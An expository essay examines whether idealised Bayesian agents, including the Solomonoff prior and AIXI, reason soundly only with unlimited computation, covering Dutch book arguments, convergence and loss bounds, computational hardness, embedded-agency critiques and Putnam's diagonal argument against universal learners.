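# Do Bayesian agents reason soundly only with unlimited computation or special assumptions?

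## What is a Bayesian agent, and what is it promised?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker. It assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about the world, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result judged by its own probabilities and preferences. Philosophers and statisticians use the model as a standard of good reasoning. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also used it to derive a mathematical description of the most capable agent possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that this description breaks down for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and so smaller than that world. Judging this argument requires knowing what the mathematics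 guarantees and under what conditions.

### Belief, evidence and choice

The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before any evidence. Each hypothesis also fixes how probable a given observation would be if the hypothesis were true; this number is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis $h$ after the evidence $e$:

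$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The denominator is the total probability the agent gave to the evidence, which is likelihood times prior, summed over all the hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the simplest case, where the evidence rules some possibilities out. The agent sets the probabilities of those possibilities to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one. If one remaining possibility was twice as likely as another before the update, it still is afterward.

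Suppose a drawer holds ten coins. Nine are fair, and one is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten. The agent picks a coin without looking, with a prior of 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "bent", tosses it and sees heads. The likelihood of heads is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.9 for the bent one. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.45 and 0.09, which sum to 0.54, so the posterior for "bent" is 0.09/0.54, or one in six. Three heads in a row from the same coin would raise it to 0.39, and ten would raise it to 0.98.

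The agent can forecast the next toss without deciding which coin it holds, by averaging the two coins' forecasts, each weighted by that coin's posterior probability. After one head, the probability of another is 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.9, or about 0.57. This weighted average of hypotheses is called a Bayesian mixture.

Choice comes next. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities $U(o)$ of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

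$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Going without has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, for an expected utility of 4, so the agent takes the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The agent therefore needs to know how much it prefers one outcome to another, not just how it ranks them.

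### Three guarantees

The oldest argument for reasoning this way, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. Suppose someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30, and treats those numbers as fair prices. They will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the proposition is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend 105 dollars to get 100 back and lose 5 dollars whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss.

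Anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices satisfy the axioms. This converse matters just as much, since there would be little point in obeying the axioms if doing so gave no protection. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to changes of belief, using bets made at different times to defend Bayes' rule. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) works through an example in which an agent who breaks the rule makes three bets, the third later than the others, and loses two cents in every possible case.

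How much this proves is disputed. People can decline to bet, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, a bookie who took the opposite side of every bet would give the incoherent agent a sure gain. The sure loss is better read as a sign that the agent's betting prices are inconsistent than as a prediction that the agent will lose money. Another argument does not involve money. If an agent's probabilities break the axioms, some other set of probabilities is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Both arguments support keeping beliefs consistent with one another, but neither guarantees that those beliefs are correct.

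Convergence does concern accuracy. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 which implies that the mixture's forecasts approach those of the process generating the data if that process is among the hypotheses and has positive prior probability, however small. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the result for the next observation. Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), give the stronger form, in which the forecasts for the entire future agree in the limit. They also stress that the result assumes little about the process, which may drift, remember its past or learn, so long as it is among the hypotheses. The guarantee holds with probability one according to the true process, so it can fail on exceptional sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, that together have probability zero under that process.

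The third guarantee, bounded loss, drops the condition that the truth is on the list. It needs a way to score forecasts. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened pays $\log(1/p)$. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a forecast of 0.5 costs one bit, and a forecast of 1 that comes true costs nothing. Since the probabilities of successive observations multiply, the losses add, and the total over a sequence $x$ is $-\log$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole of $x$. Now treat the hypotheses as a panel of experts. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that one of them gives to the sequence, $w$ its prior weight, and $\xi(x)$ the probability that the mixture gives. Every term in the mixture's sum is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as this expert's own term, and taking logarithms finishes the proof:

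$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x)$$

$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log \mu(x) + \log\frac{1}{w}$$

The mixture loses at most $\log(1/w)$ more than the expert. In the coin example, the "bent" hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, so the agent is never more than $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits, behind someone who knew from the start that the coin was bent. After ten heads in a row, it is 3.29 bits behind. An agent that spreads its prior evenly over a million experts stays within 20 bits of the best of them on a sequence of any length.

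The derivation assumes nothing about where the sequence came from, so, as Sterkenburg notes, the bound holds on every sequence, with no exceptions of probability zero. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the mechanism as a way of allotting trust. Whenever an expert forecasts a little better than the agent, the agent shifts weight towards it, and ends up copying the expert before losing more than the bound allows. However, the bound covers only the accuracy of predictions under one scoring rule. More can be proved when the true process is among the agent's hypotheses. For this case, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* allows any bounded loss function and compares the Bayesian forecaster with one who knows the true process. If the informed forecaster's total loss stays finite, so does the Bayesian's; if it grows without limit, the ratio of the two tends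 to one.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The only drawback of adding an expert is that it leaves less weight for the others, so the bound gives a reason to add more. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff included every computer program as an expert.

Picture a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips instead of a program someone wrote. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. A particular program of length $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

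$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine and $|p|$ the length of the program $p$. To avoid double counting, the sum includes each program only up to the last bit that the machine has read when it finishes printing $x$. A ten-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, which is how a preference for short explanations gets in. Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one.

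The Solomonoff prior can also be written as a Bayesian mixture, $\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$, in which each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight set by $K(\nu)$, the length of its shortest description. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, note that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. The loss bound then means that if a probabilistic program has code 1,000 bits long, the Solomonoff prior loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program does on any data, however long the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also give a bound on errors when the data come from a computable process. If a predictor who knows the process makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{E}$.

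That is a predictor and not yet an agent. Marcus Hutter added the choosing in 2000 and named the result AIXI. At each step $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a number it wants to be high. This goes on until a final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for the next action in a single line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

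The equation is easiest to read from right to left. $q$ is a program standing for a possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The last sum includes every program that would output exactly these observations and rewards given the agent's actions, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in the Solomonoff prior. It leaves out programs that contradict what the agent has already seen, which is the Bayesian update. The bracket contains the reward from now until the end. To its left, maxima and sums alternate because the agent assumes it will take the best action at each of its future moves and averages over the environment's possible responses. AIXI takes the action that leads to the highest total. It needs no extra rule for exploration, because an action that teaches the agent something useful raises the rewards it can expect later.

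According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. MIRI calls the result "fairly trivial", since AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that average. That seems fair, and it means that most of AIXI's appeal depends on the breadth of its prior.

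### What no program can compute

Neither the Solomonoff prior nor AIXI is computable, so no computer can run them, however fast it is. A quantity is computable if some program can produce it to any stated accuracy in finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any program. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No single program can do this correctly for all programs.

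A program can still approach the answer. It can run the program in question, display "no" while that program is running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The display changes at most once and is eventually right in every case, but someone who reads "no" after a billion steps cannot tell whether that answer is final. Quantities of this kind are called limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive outputs converge on them without any sign of how close they are. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to one that gives a preliminary answer whenever the user interrupts it. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

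The Solomonoff prior meets the same obstacle. One can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-|p|}$ each time one of them prints $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$ without exceeding it, but some of the programs still running may yet print $x$, and no general method can determine which. Predictions are harder to approximate, and are only limit-computable. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the ratio of $M(x1)$ to $M(x)$, and since the estimates of both keep rising, the estimated ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg concludes that a later approximation need not be better than an earlier one.

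AIXI in its exact form is not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter attribute this partly to the fact that two actions can have exactly equal value, which no program can reliably detect. As a program refines its estimates of the two values, their order could keep switching forever, and its choice would switch too. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that only has to come within some small margin of the best value is limit-computable. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because no real program could approximate an agent that lacks it.

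A program could calculate the Solomonoff prior's predictions to any accuracy if it had access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops. No finite increase in speed or memory would turn an ordinary computer into a halting oracle.

### What the guarantees assume

These results rest on three assumptions, and different results need different ones. One is realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is among the hypotheses with positive prior probability. Convergence depends on it, but the loss bound does not. Leike and Hutter consider it a weak assumption for AIXI because the class of hypotheses is so large, and Genewein and colleagues observe that this class covers every physical process if a computer could in principle simulate all of them. MIRI argues that one should not describe AIXI as betting on a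 computable world, because as a predictor it keeps pace with every computable rival even if the world is not computable. But according to MIRI, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Bayesian reasoning assumes it in two places. First, the probability axioms require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of one, and an agent that doesn't is no longer protected against Dutch books. Second, Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, which an agent can't supply if it can't work out what a hypothesis predicts.

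The remaining assumption is that the agent is outside its world and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and AIXI is dualistic by construction. Its hypotheses are computable programs, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

A real agent is finite, has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, and is part of its world. It can therefore fail in ways that the theorems don't rule out, and for each failure we need to know what would fix it. A faster machine with more memory might be enough. The fix might instead require unbounded computation, such as a halting oracle would provide, or a special property built into the agent or its prior. For some failures, there may be no known fix.

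## How do these faults differ from the complaint that Bayesian inference is too expensive?

The most familiar objection to Bayesian reasoning is that the calculations take too much time and memory. This objection is serious, and computer scientists have proved much of it. Demski and Garrabrant describe failures that would remain even if the calculations took little time and memory. Some defenders of Bayesian designs doubt that the two complaints are separate.

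### How hard the calculation is

The agent with the drawer of coins had two hypotheses to compare. Most real problems involve many uncertain quantities that depend on one another, and a common way to write them down is a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with a node for each quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

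$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The format is compact. A hundred yes-or-no quantities, each with at most three parents, need at most 800 numbers, while a list of every combination would have $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. But using the format to answer a question, such as how probable a disease is given certain symptoms, can take too much computation. The direct method adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit. Going through all $2^{100}$ combinations at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

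Cleverer methods skip much of the adding, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof, which Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, encodes a logic puzzle as a network. A fair coin sets each of the puzzle's variables, and further nodes check whether the puzzle's conditions hold. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

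Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing a probability to within a fixed distance of the right value, or within a fixed percentage of it, is NP-hard. Much the same is true for algorithms that make random choices and only usually succeed.

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, raises this complaint against cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian and assume that the brain approximates the hard parts. The paper's example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability reaches a given threshold, however low. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that approximation algorithms, which often run quickly in practice, do so only on some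 inputs, and that modellers should say which. For instance, even the exact calculation is fast if a network's connections are close enough to a tree. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) adds the condition that each variable has few possible values.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that choosing the best action is no easier than calculating a probability, even though the agent only needs to know which option comes out ahead. In Liu's model, the agent knows how a signal is produced but has no table of likelihoods, like an investor reading a company's report who understands accounting and auditing. If a single action is best in every state of the world, the agent can ignore the signal. Otherwise, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm picks the best action after every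 signal from every possible source, even when only two signals can occur.

The umbrella problem illustrates how little a fast algorithm can guarantee. In one version, carrying the umbrella is worth 4 in any weather, and going without is worth 2 in the rain and 8 in the dry. Either action, chosen without looking at the signal, gets at least half of the best possible result in both kinds of weather. By Liu's theorem, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than half after every signal. The guarantee is higher when results are averaged over signals. With a 0.6 probability of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for someone who always knows the weather, so ignoring the signal gets 79% of the ideal. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage for every source of signals. These are worst cases, as Liu stresses, and many particular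 sources are easy to interpret.

The agent also can't simply include thinking time among the things it weighs. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, an essay by a practitioner of Bayesian statistics, points out that working out how long a calculation is worth continuing requires another calculation, which also takes time, and so on without end.

### What approximation buys

Statisticians have known about these results for decades and still use Bayesian methods every day. Sampling methods draw random combinations in proportion to their probability and count how often each answer turns up. Variational methods replace the true posterior with the closest member of some simpler family. But according to the same essay, samplers can take hours to run, and variational results are "mixed and sometimes surprising".

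Another approach is to restrict the models. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such probabilities, they found a fast randomised algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the answer. Intuitively, the restriction helps because the logic puzzle needs nodes that follow rules almost without exception, and enough randomness prevents this. Liu also shows that if the number of possible signals is modest, an agent can simulate the source many times, record which signals each state of the world tends to produce, and choose well on average with high probability.

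*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a working agent that approximates AIXI by replacing both of its impossible parts. The agent's hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, rather than all programs. An existing algorithm, context tree weighting, averages over all such trees up to a given depth, exactly and with little computation, giving small trees more weight. Instead of searching every possible future, the agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand and devotes more of these simulations to actions that look promising.

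The agent learned several small games from scratch. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent came close to optimal play after 25,000 rounds, using 25,000 simulated futures and 10.6 seconds of computing per move. A simple maze took 250 simulations and a tenth of a second per move. In a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, where the player sees only its immediate surroundings, the agent's score rose with experience and with the number of simulations. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

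The agent plays better with more computing, which fits the complaint that Bayesian inference needs too much computation. But Veness and colleagues also name a limitation that longer searches would not fix. Their agent does badly in any environment that a suffix tree of limited depth predicts poorly, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. A larger class of models would help, but if the class grows to include every program, the agent is AIXI again, which no computer can run.

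### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter used the arithmetical hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, to work out how far AIXI lies beyond ordinary computers. Level 1 contains whatever an ordinary program can compute. Level 2 contains whatever a program could compute with a halting oracle, which is exactly the limit-computable quantities. Level 3 needs an oracle for the halting of level-2 programs, and higher levels follow the same pattern. The table gives the highest level that each kind of agent could need.

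| Agent | To find the best action | To come within a fixed margin of it |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows its (computable) environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed, finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with no final step, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with no final step, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Accepting a small margin of error lowers the problem by one level, since exact ties no longer matter. The original definition also counts rewards only in futures that never end, although some of AIXI's hypotheses describe environments that may stop producing observations. The original agent would therefore choose a tiny reward in a world that continues forever with no further reward over a reward of 1 after which everything stops. Leike and Hutter's revised definition corrects this and lowers the problem by another level. With a margin of error, the revised agent is the limit-computable version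 of AIXI they were looking for.

Their proof that AIXI is not computable has little to do with speed. Suppose that some program did compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs a copy of this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. Since this environment is computable, it is among AIXI's hypotheses with some prior weight $w$. It correctly predicts everything the agent sees before departing, so its weight never falls below $w$, and the agent always values departing at $w$ or more. As the agent keeps matching the copy, it learns to predict that doing so gives zero reward. It eventually values matching the copy at less than $w$ and must depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

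The argument applies to any program, regardless of its speed or the machine's memory. An environment defeats the program by running it and responding to the result.

### Objections to easy calculations

Other well-known complaints about Bayesian reasoning arise even when the computation is trivial. The best known is about the choice of prior. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.1 that the coin is bent reaches 0.39 after three heads in a row, while one that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.85. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and neither the rule nor the evidence can show which prior was right.

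This is a gap in the theory, but the guarantees still hold. Both agents converge on the truth, and after ten heads they reach 0.98 and 0.997. The bounds on their losses differ by only 2.3 bits, however many times the coin is tossed. The complaint is that too many priors are acceptable, whereas Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with situations where a guarantee fails for every prior the agent could actually use, or holds only for priors with some special property. Two related problems are harder to dismiss. Some priors leave out the truth altogether, and priors over all programs give early forecasts that depend heavily on the choice of universal machine.

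The problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980, is subtler. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit of Mercury turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. A Bayesian seems unable to agree with them. By 1915 the observation $e$ was already certain, so $P(e) = 1$. Its probability given the theory $h$ is then also 1, and Bayes' rule gives

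$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{1 \times P(h)}{1} = P(h)$$

so the evidence adds nothing.

One reply is to ask how much the observation would have raised the theory's probability for someone who did not already know about the observation, although it is often unclear what such a person would have believed. Daniel Garber proposed another reply in 1983, that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that the theory implies the shift in the orbit. This is plausible, but it cannot apply to an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, because that agent would already have known what the theory implies.

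An ideal Bayesian agent that had relativity among its hypotheses from the start would have raised the theory's probability as soon as astronomers reported their measurements. By 1915 its forecasts would already reflect them, and the only open question would be how to describe the support they gave. The practical difficulty arises for agents that think of a theory late or are slow to see what it implies. For them, the problem of old evidence results from a missing hypothesis or a lack of logical omniscience, so it should not count as a separate fault.

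### "Different in kind"

Demski and Garrabrant anticipate that readers will mistake their argument for an objection about computing time. In *Embedded World-Models* they imagine a programmer complaining that nobody would ever run a computer science theorist's model because it would take far too long. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that will also matter for programs people do run. MIRI sides with the theorist and says its complaint about AIXI is not that AIXI is "an idealization you can't run".

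The complaint is that AIXI, as an idealisation, leaves out part of what it should explain. It may well help explain an agent that does roughly Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate list of hypotheses. But an agent inside its world must also do other things, such as represent a world that includes its own thinking. According to MIRI, these problems are "different in kind", and a better approximation of AIXI would not solve them, because AIXI never faces them.

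The opposing view is that every such fault arises because a real agent only approximates the ideal, and that more computing or a few repairs will close the gap. A moderate form of this view appears in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It grants that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, but expects that an "embarrassingly small modification" could overcome or at least patch the resulting problems. The essay notes that people managed for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world, and that many people expect large language models to reach general intelligence even though their usual training does nothing about embeddedness either. The limit-computable version of AIXI also supports this view, since it shows that a program can at least approach nearly ideal behaviour.

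A fault is approximation error if there is a fixed right answer that the agent approaches as it computes for longer. Suppose an agent has a network of a hundred yes-or-no quantities and wants the probability of one of them, given evidence that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring. It draws a million random combinations and keeps the roughly 10,000 that match the evidence. Its estimate is typically within about half a percentage point of the truth, and drawing a hundred times as many combinations cuts the error by a factor of ten. If the evidence had a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of occurring, the agent would wait aeons for a single match. The hardness results are about cases like this, but the right answer is still fixed, and the agent would approach it given enough time.

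Now suppose the agent has to forecast every minute whether a lamp will be on. An engineer has connected the lamp to the memory that holds the agent's forecast, so that the lamp comes on if the agent's probability for "on" is below one half and stays off otherwise. The agent treats the lamp as a coin of unknown bias and starts with all biases equally likely. Applying Bayes' rule then takes only simple arithmetic, because after $k$ "ons" in $n$ minutes, the probability of another is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

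| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for "on" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Lamp | off | on | off | on | off | on |

The lamp alternates, so a child watching it could soon predict it perfectly. The agent loses at least one bit every minute forever, because it never assigns a probability above one half to what happens. Adding the hypothesis that the lamp alternates helps only briefly. Once that hypothesis has raised the forecast for an "on" minute to one half, the lamp stays off and breaks the pattern. A faster computer would only let the agent reach a different forecast, and the lamp's state would depend on that forecast too. No forecast is right, because the lamp stays off if the agent forecasts 1 and turns on if it forecasts 0.

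Even an agent that used a halting oracle to forecast from the exact Solomonoff prior would still lose at least one bit per minute if the lamp responded to its forecasts. The loss therefore can't measure how far a real agent falls short of that ideal. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, objects to a related defence of human reasoning, and considers it simply mistaken, on a reasonable understanding of approximation, to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality.

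The lamp is only the simplest case of the problem, though a defender can answer that nobody wires lamps to forecasters. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about a related puzzle in which an outsider can read the agent's code, saying that such situations occur "approximately never in practice". But MIRI compares the problem to mapping the route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, set out to prove it wrong. It finds the same structure in rock-paper-scissors between players trying to predict each other, which requires only an opponent who is good at guessing.

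The lamp example shows that at least one fault is not approximation error, which refutes the view that all of them are. It doesn't settle how many of the others are different in kind, or whether small repairs would be enough. The two camps are closer on that question than they first appear. The essay was originally titled as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Its author now calls that a drastic overstatement and considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but too informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aim to state AIXI's alleged failures as an embedded agent precisely enough to prove that they occur.

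## Can a computable Bayesian learn every pattern that a computer can produce?

No computable agent, Bayesian or otherwise, can learn every pattern that a computer can produce. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for any computable predictor, some program prints a fixed sequence that the predictor never learns. A lamp wired to an agent's memory can also prove every one of the agent's forecasts wrong, but Putnam's sequence needs no such connection. How much Putnam's result matters depends on what counts as learning, and Bayesian agents do much better by some definitions than by others.

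### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define mathematically how strongly any evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam treated such a definition as the design of a learning machine and set two conditions. The machine should eventually pick up every computable pattern, because human methods of inquiry would. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it as a method. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both conditions.

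For any computable predictor that reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next symbol, a program can print an infinite sequence in which the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half. The program starts with the empty string. At each step, it runs the predictor on the string so far and adds the symbol with the lower probability, or either symbol if they tie.

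Laplace's rule of succession, the $(k+1)/(n+2)$ rule that the agent applied to the lamp, is a simple case. It starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2. If a tie counts as a prediction of 1, the rule predicts 1, and the sequence begins with 0. The probability of 1 then drops to 1/3, so the rule predicts 0, and the next symbol is 1. The counts are now equal, so the probability returns to 1/2 and the cycle repeats. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the rule predicts every symbol wrongly.

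The lamp also alternated, but it would break the pattern as soon as the agent learned it. Putnam's sequence keeps alternating whatever anyone predicts, so an agent that gives the alternating sequence a prior weight of $w$ will learn it after losing at most $\log(1/w)$. But this improved agent is also a computable predictor, so it fails to learn another computable sequence. No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, even though each sequence has some predictor that learns it.

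Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result in terms of priors: every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The prior gives each symbol of this sequence a probability of at most one half, given the symbols before it. Its probability for the first $n$ symbols is therefore at most $2^{-n}$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The sequence can be as simple as 0 repeated forever if the prior treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin.

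Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that these sequences can be simple. A program can defeat a predictor by running it and printing the opposite of each prediction, so the program needs only a fixed number of bits more than the predictor itself. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple pattern, and a predictor that can learn every sequence printed by programs of up to $n$ bits must itself be at least about $n$ bits long.

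Legg also showed that a predictor of about that length exists. It contains a count of the programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. At each step, it runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then copies its prediction from one that agrees with the data. Without the count, it would have no way to determine when to stop waiting for the rest. No program can compute the count for every $n$, so someone would have to supply it. Such a program would make it possible to build the universal predictor that Putnam ruled out.

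Predicting at random doesn't help either, as Legg points out, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The result also holds when computing time is limited, since reversing a prediction takes almost no time. A faster computer with more memory can run a larger predictor, which learns more patterns, but that predictor will still fail to learn some pattern of about its own size.

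### Learning from a list

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot (2025) examines how limits on computation affect two learning methods that work perfectly without them. In both, the agent knows that its data come from one of the sequences on some list, which may be infinite. An agent that learns by enumeration goes through the list in order, perhaps from simpler to more complex sequences, and predicts with the first one that fits the data so far. Only finitely many false sequences come before the true one, and the data eventually rule out each of them, so from some point on every prediction is correct. A Bayesian agent that gives every sequence on the list a positive prior probability approaches certainty about the true one as it sees more data.

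A computable agent needs a program that generates the list. Given $k$ and $n$, the program must return the $n$th symbol of the $k$th sequence. No such program covers all the computable sequences. If one did, flipping the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on would give a computable sequence that differs from every sequence on the list.

Listing all programs is easy, but some of them run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general test can identify them. Belot therefore distinguishes total predictors, which return a prediction for every possible string of data, from partial predictors, which may run forever on some strings. Either kind learns a sequence if its predictions are wrong or missing only finitely many times.

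Partial predictors can learn far more, and the standard example is the set of self-describing sequences. With all programs numbered in some fixed order, a sequence is self-describing if it begins with $k$ 0s followed by a 1, and program number $k$ prints the whole sequence. A partial predictor can learn every such sequence with a single mistake. It predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, then counts the 0s and runs the program with that number to predict the rest. On other data it may get stuck, because the program it runs may never print anything.

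No total predictor can learn all the self-describing sequences. For any total predictor and each $k$, there is a sequence that starts with $k$ 0s and a 1, after which every symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The recursion theorem guarantees that, for some $k$, program number $k$ prints the $k$th of these sequences. That sequence is self-describing, and the predictor gets every symbol after the first 1 wrong. The argument fails for partial predictors because there is no opposite to print when the predictor gives no answer.

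Belot uses a game to state the difference more generally. Two players take turns adding symbols to a sequence. One wants the infinite result to belong to a given class, and the other wants to keep it out. If some program always wins when playing to keep it out, the class is "effectively meagre". A total predictor can do better than random guessing on every sequence in a class only if the class is effectively meagre. A theorem that Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved in 1998 implies that the class of self-describing sequences is not effectively meagre, so no total predictor can do better than random guessing on all of them.

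Each of these sequences reveals which program prints it, so they could be dismissed as a coding trick. Belot accepts that the predictor exploits the numbering, but answers with a method that doesn't, published by Karlis Podnieks in 1975. After $n$ symbols, the method runs roughly the first $\log_2 n$ programs in parallel until one of them reproduces all the data and supplies the next symbol. A program that makes a wrong prediction is never used again, so the method makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in a million symbols. If the true program is number $N$, the method may also fail to answer during the first $2^N$ symbols. The proportion of wrong or missing predictions therefore tends to zero on every computable sequence.

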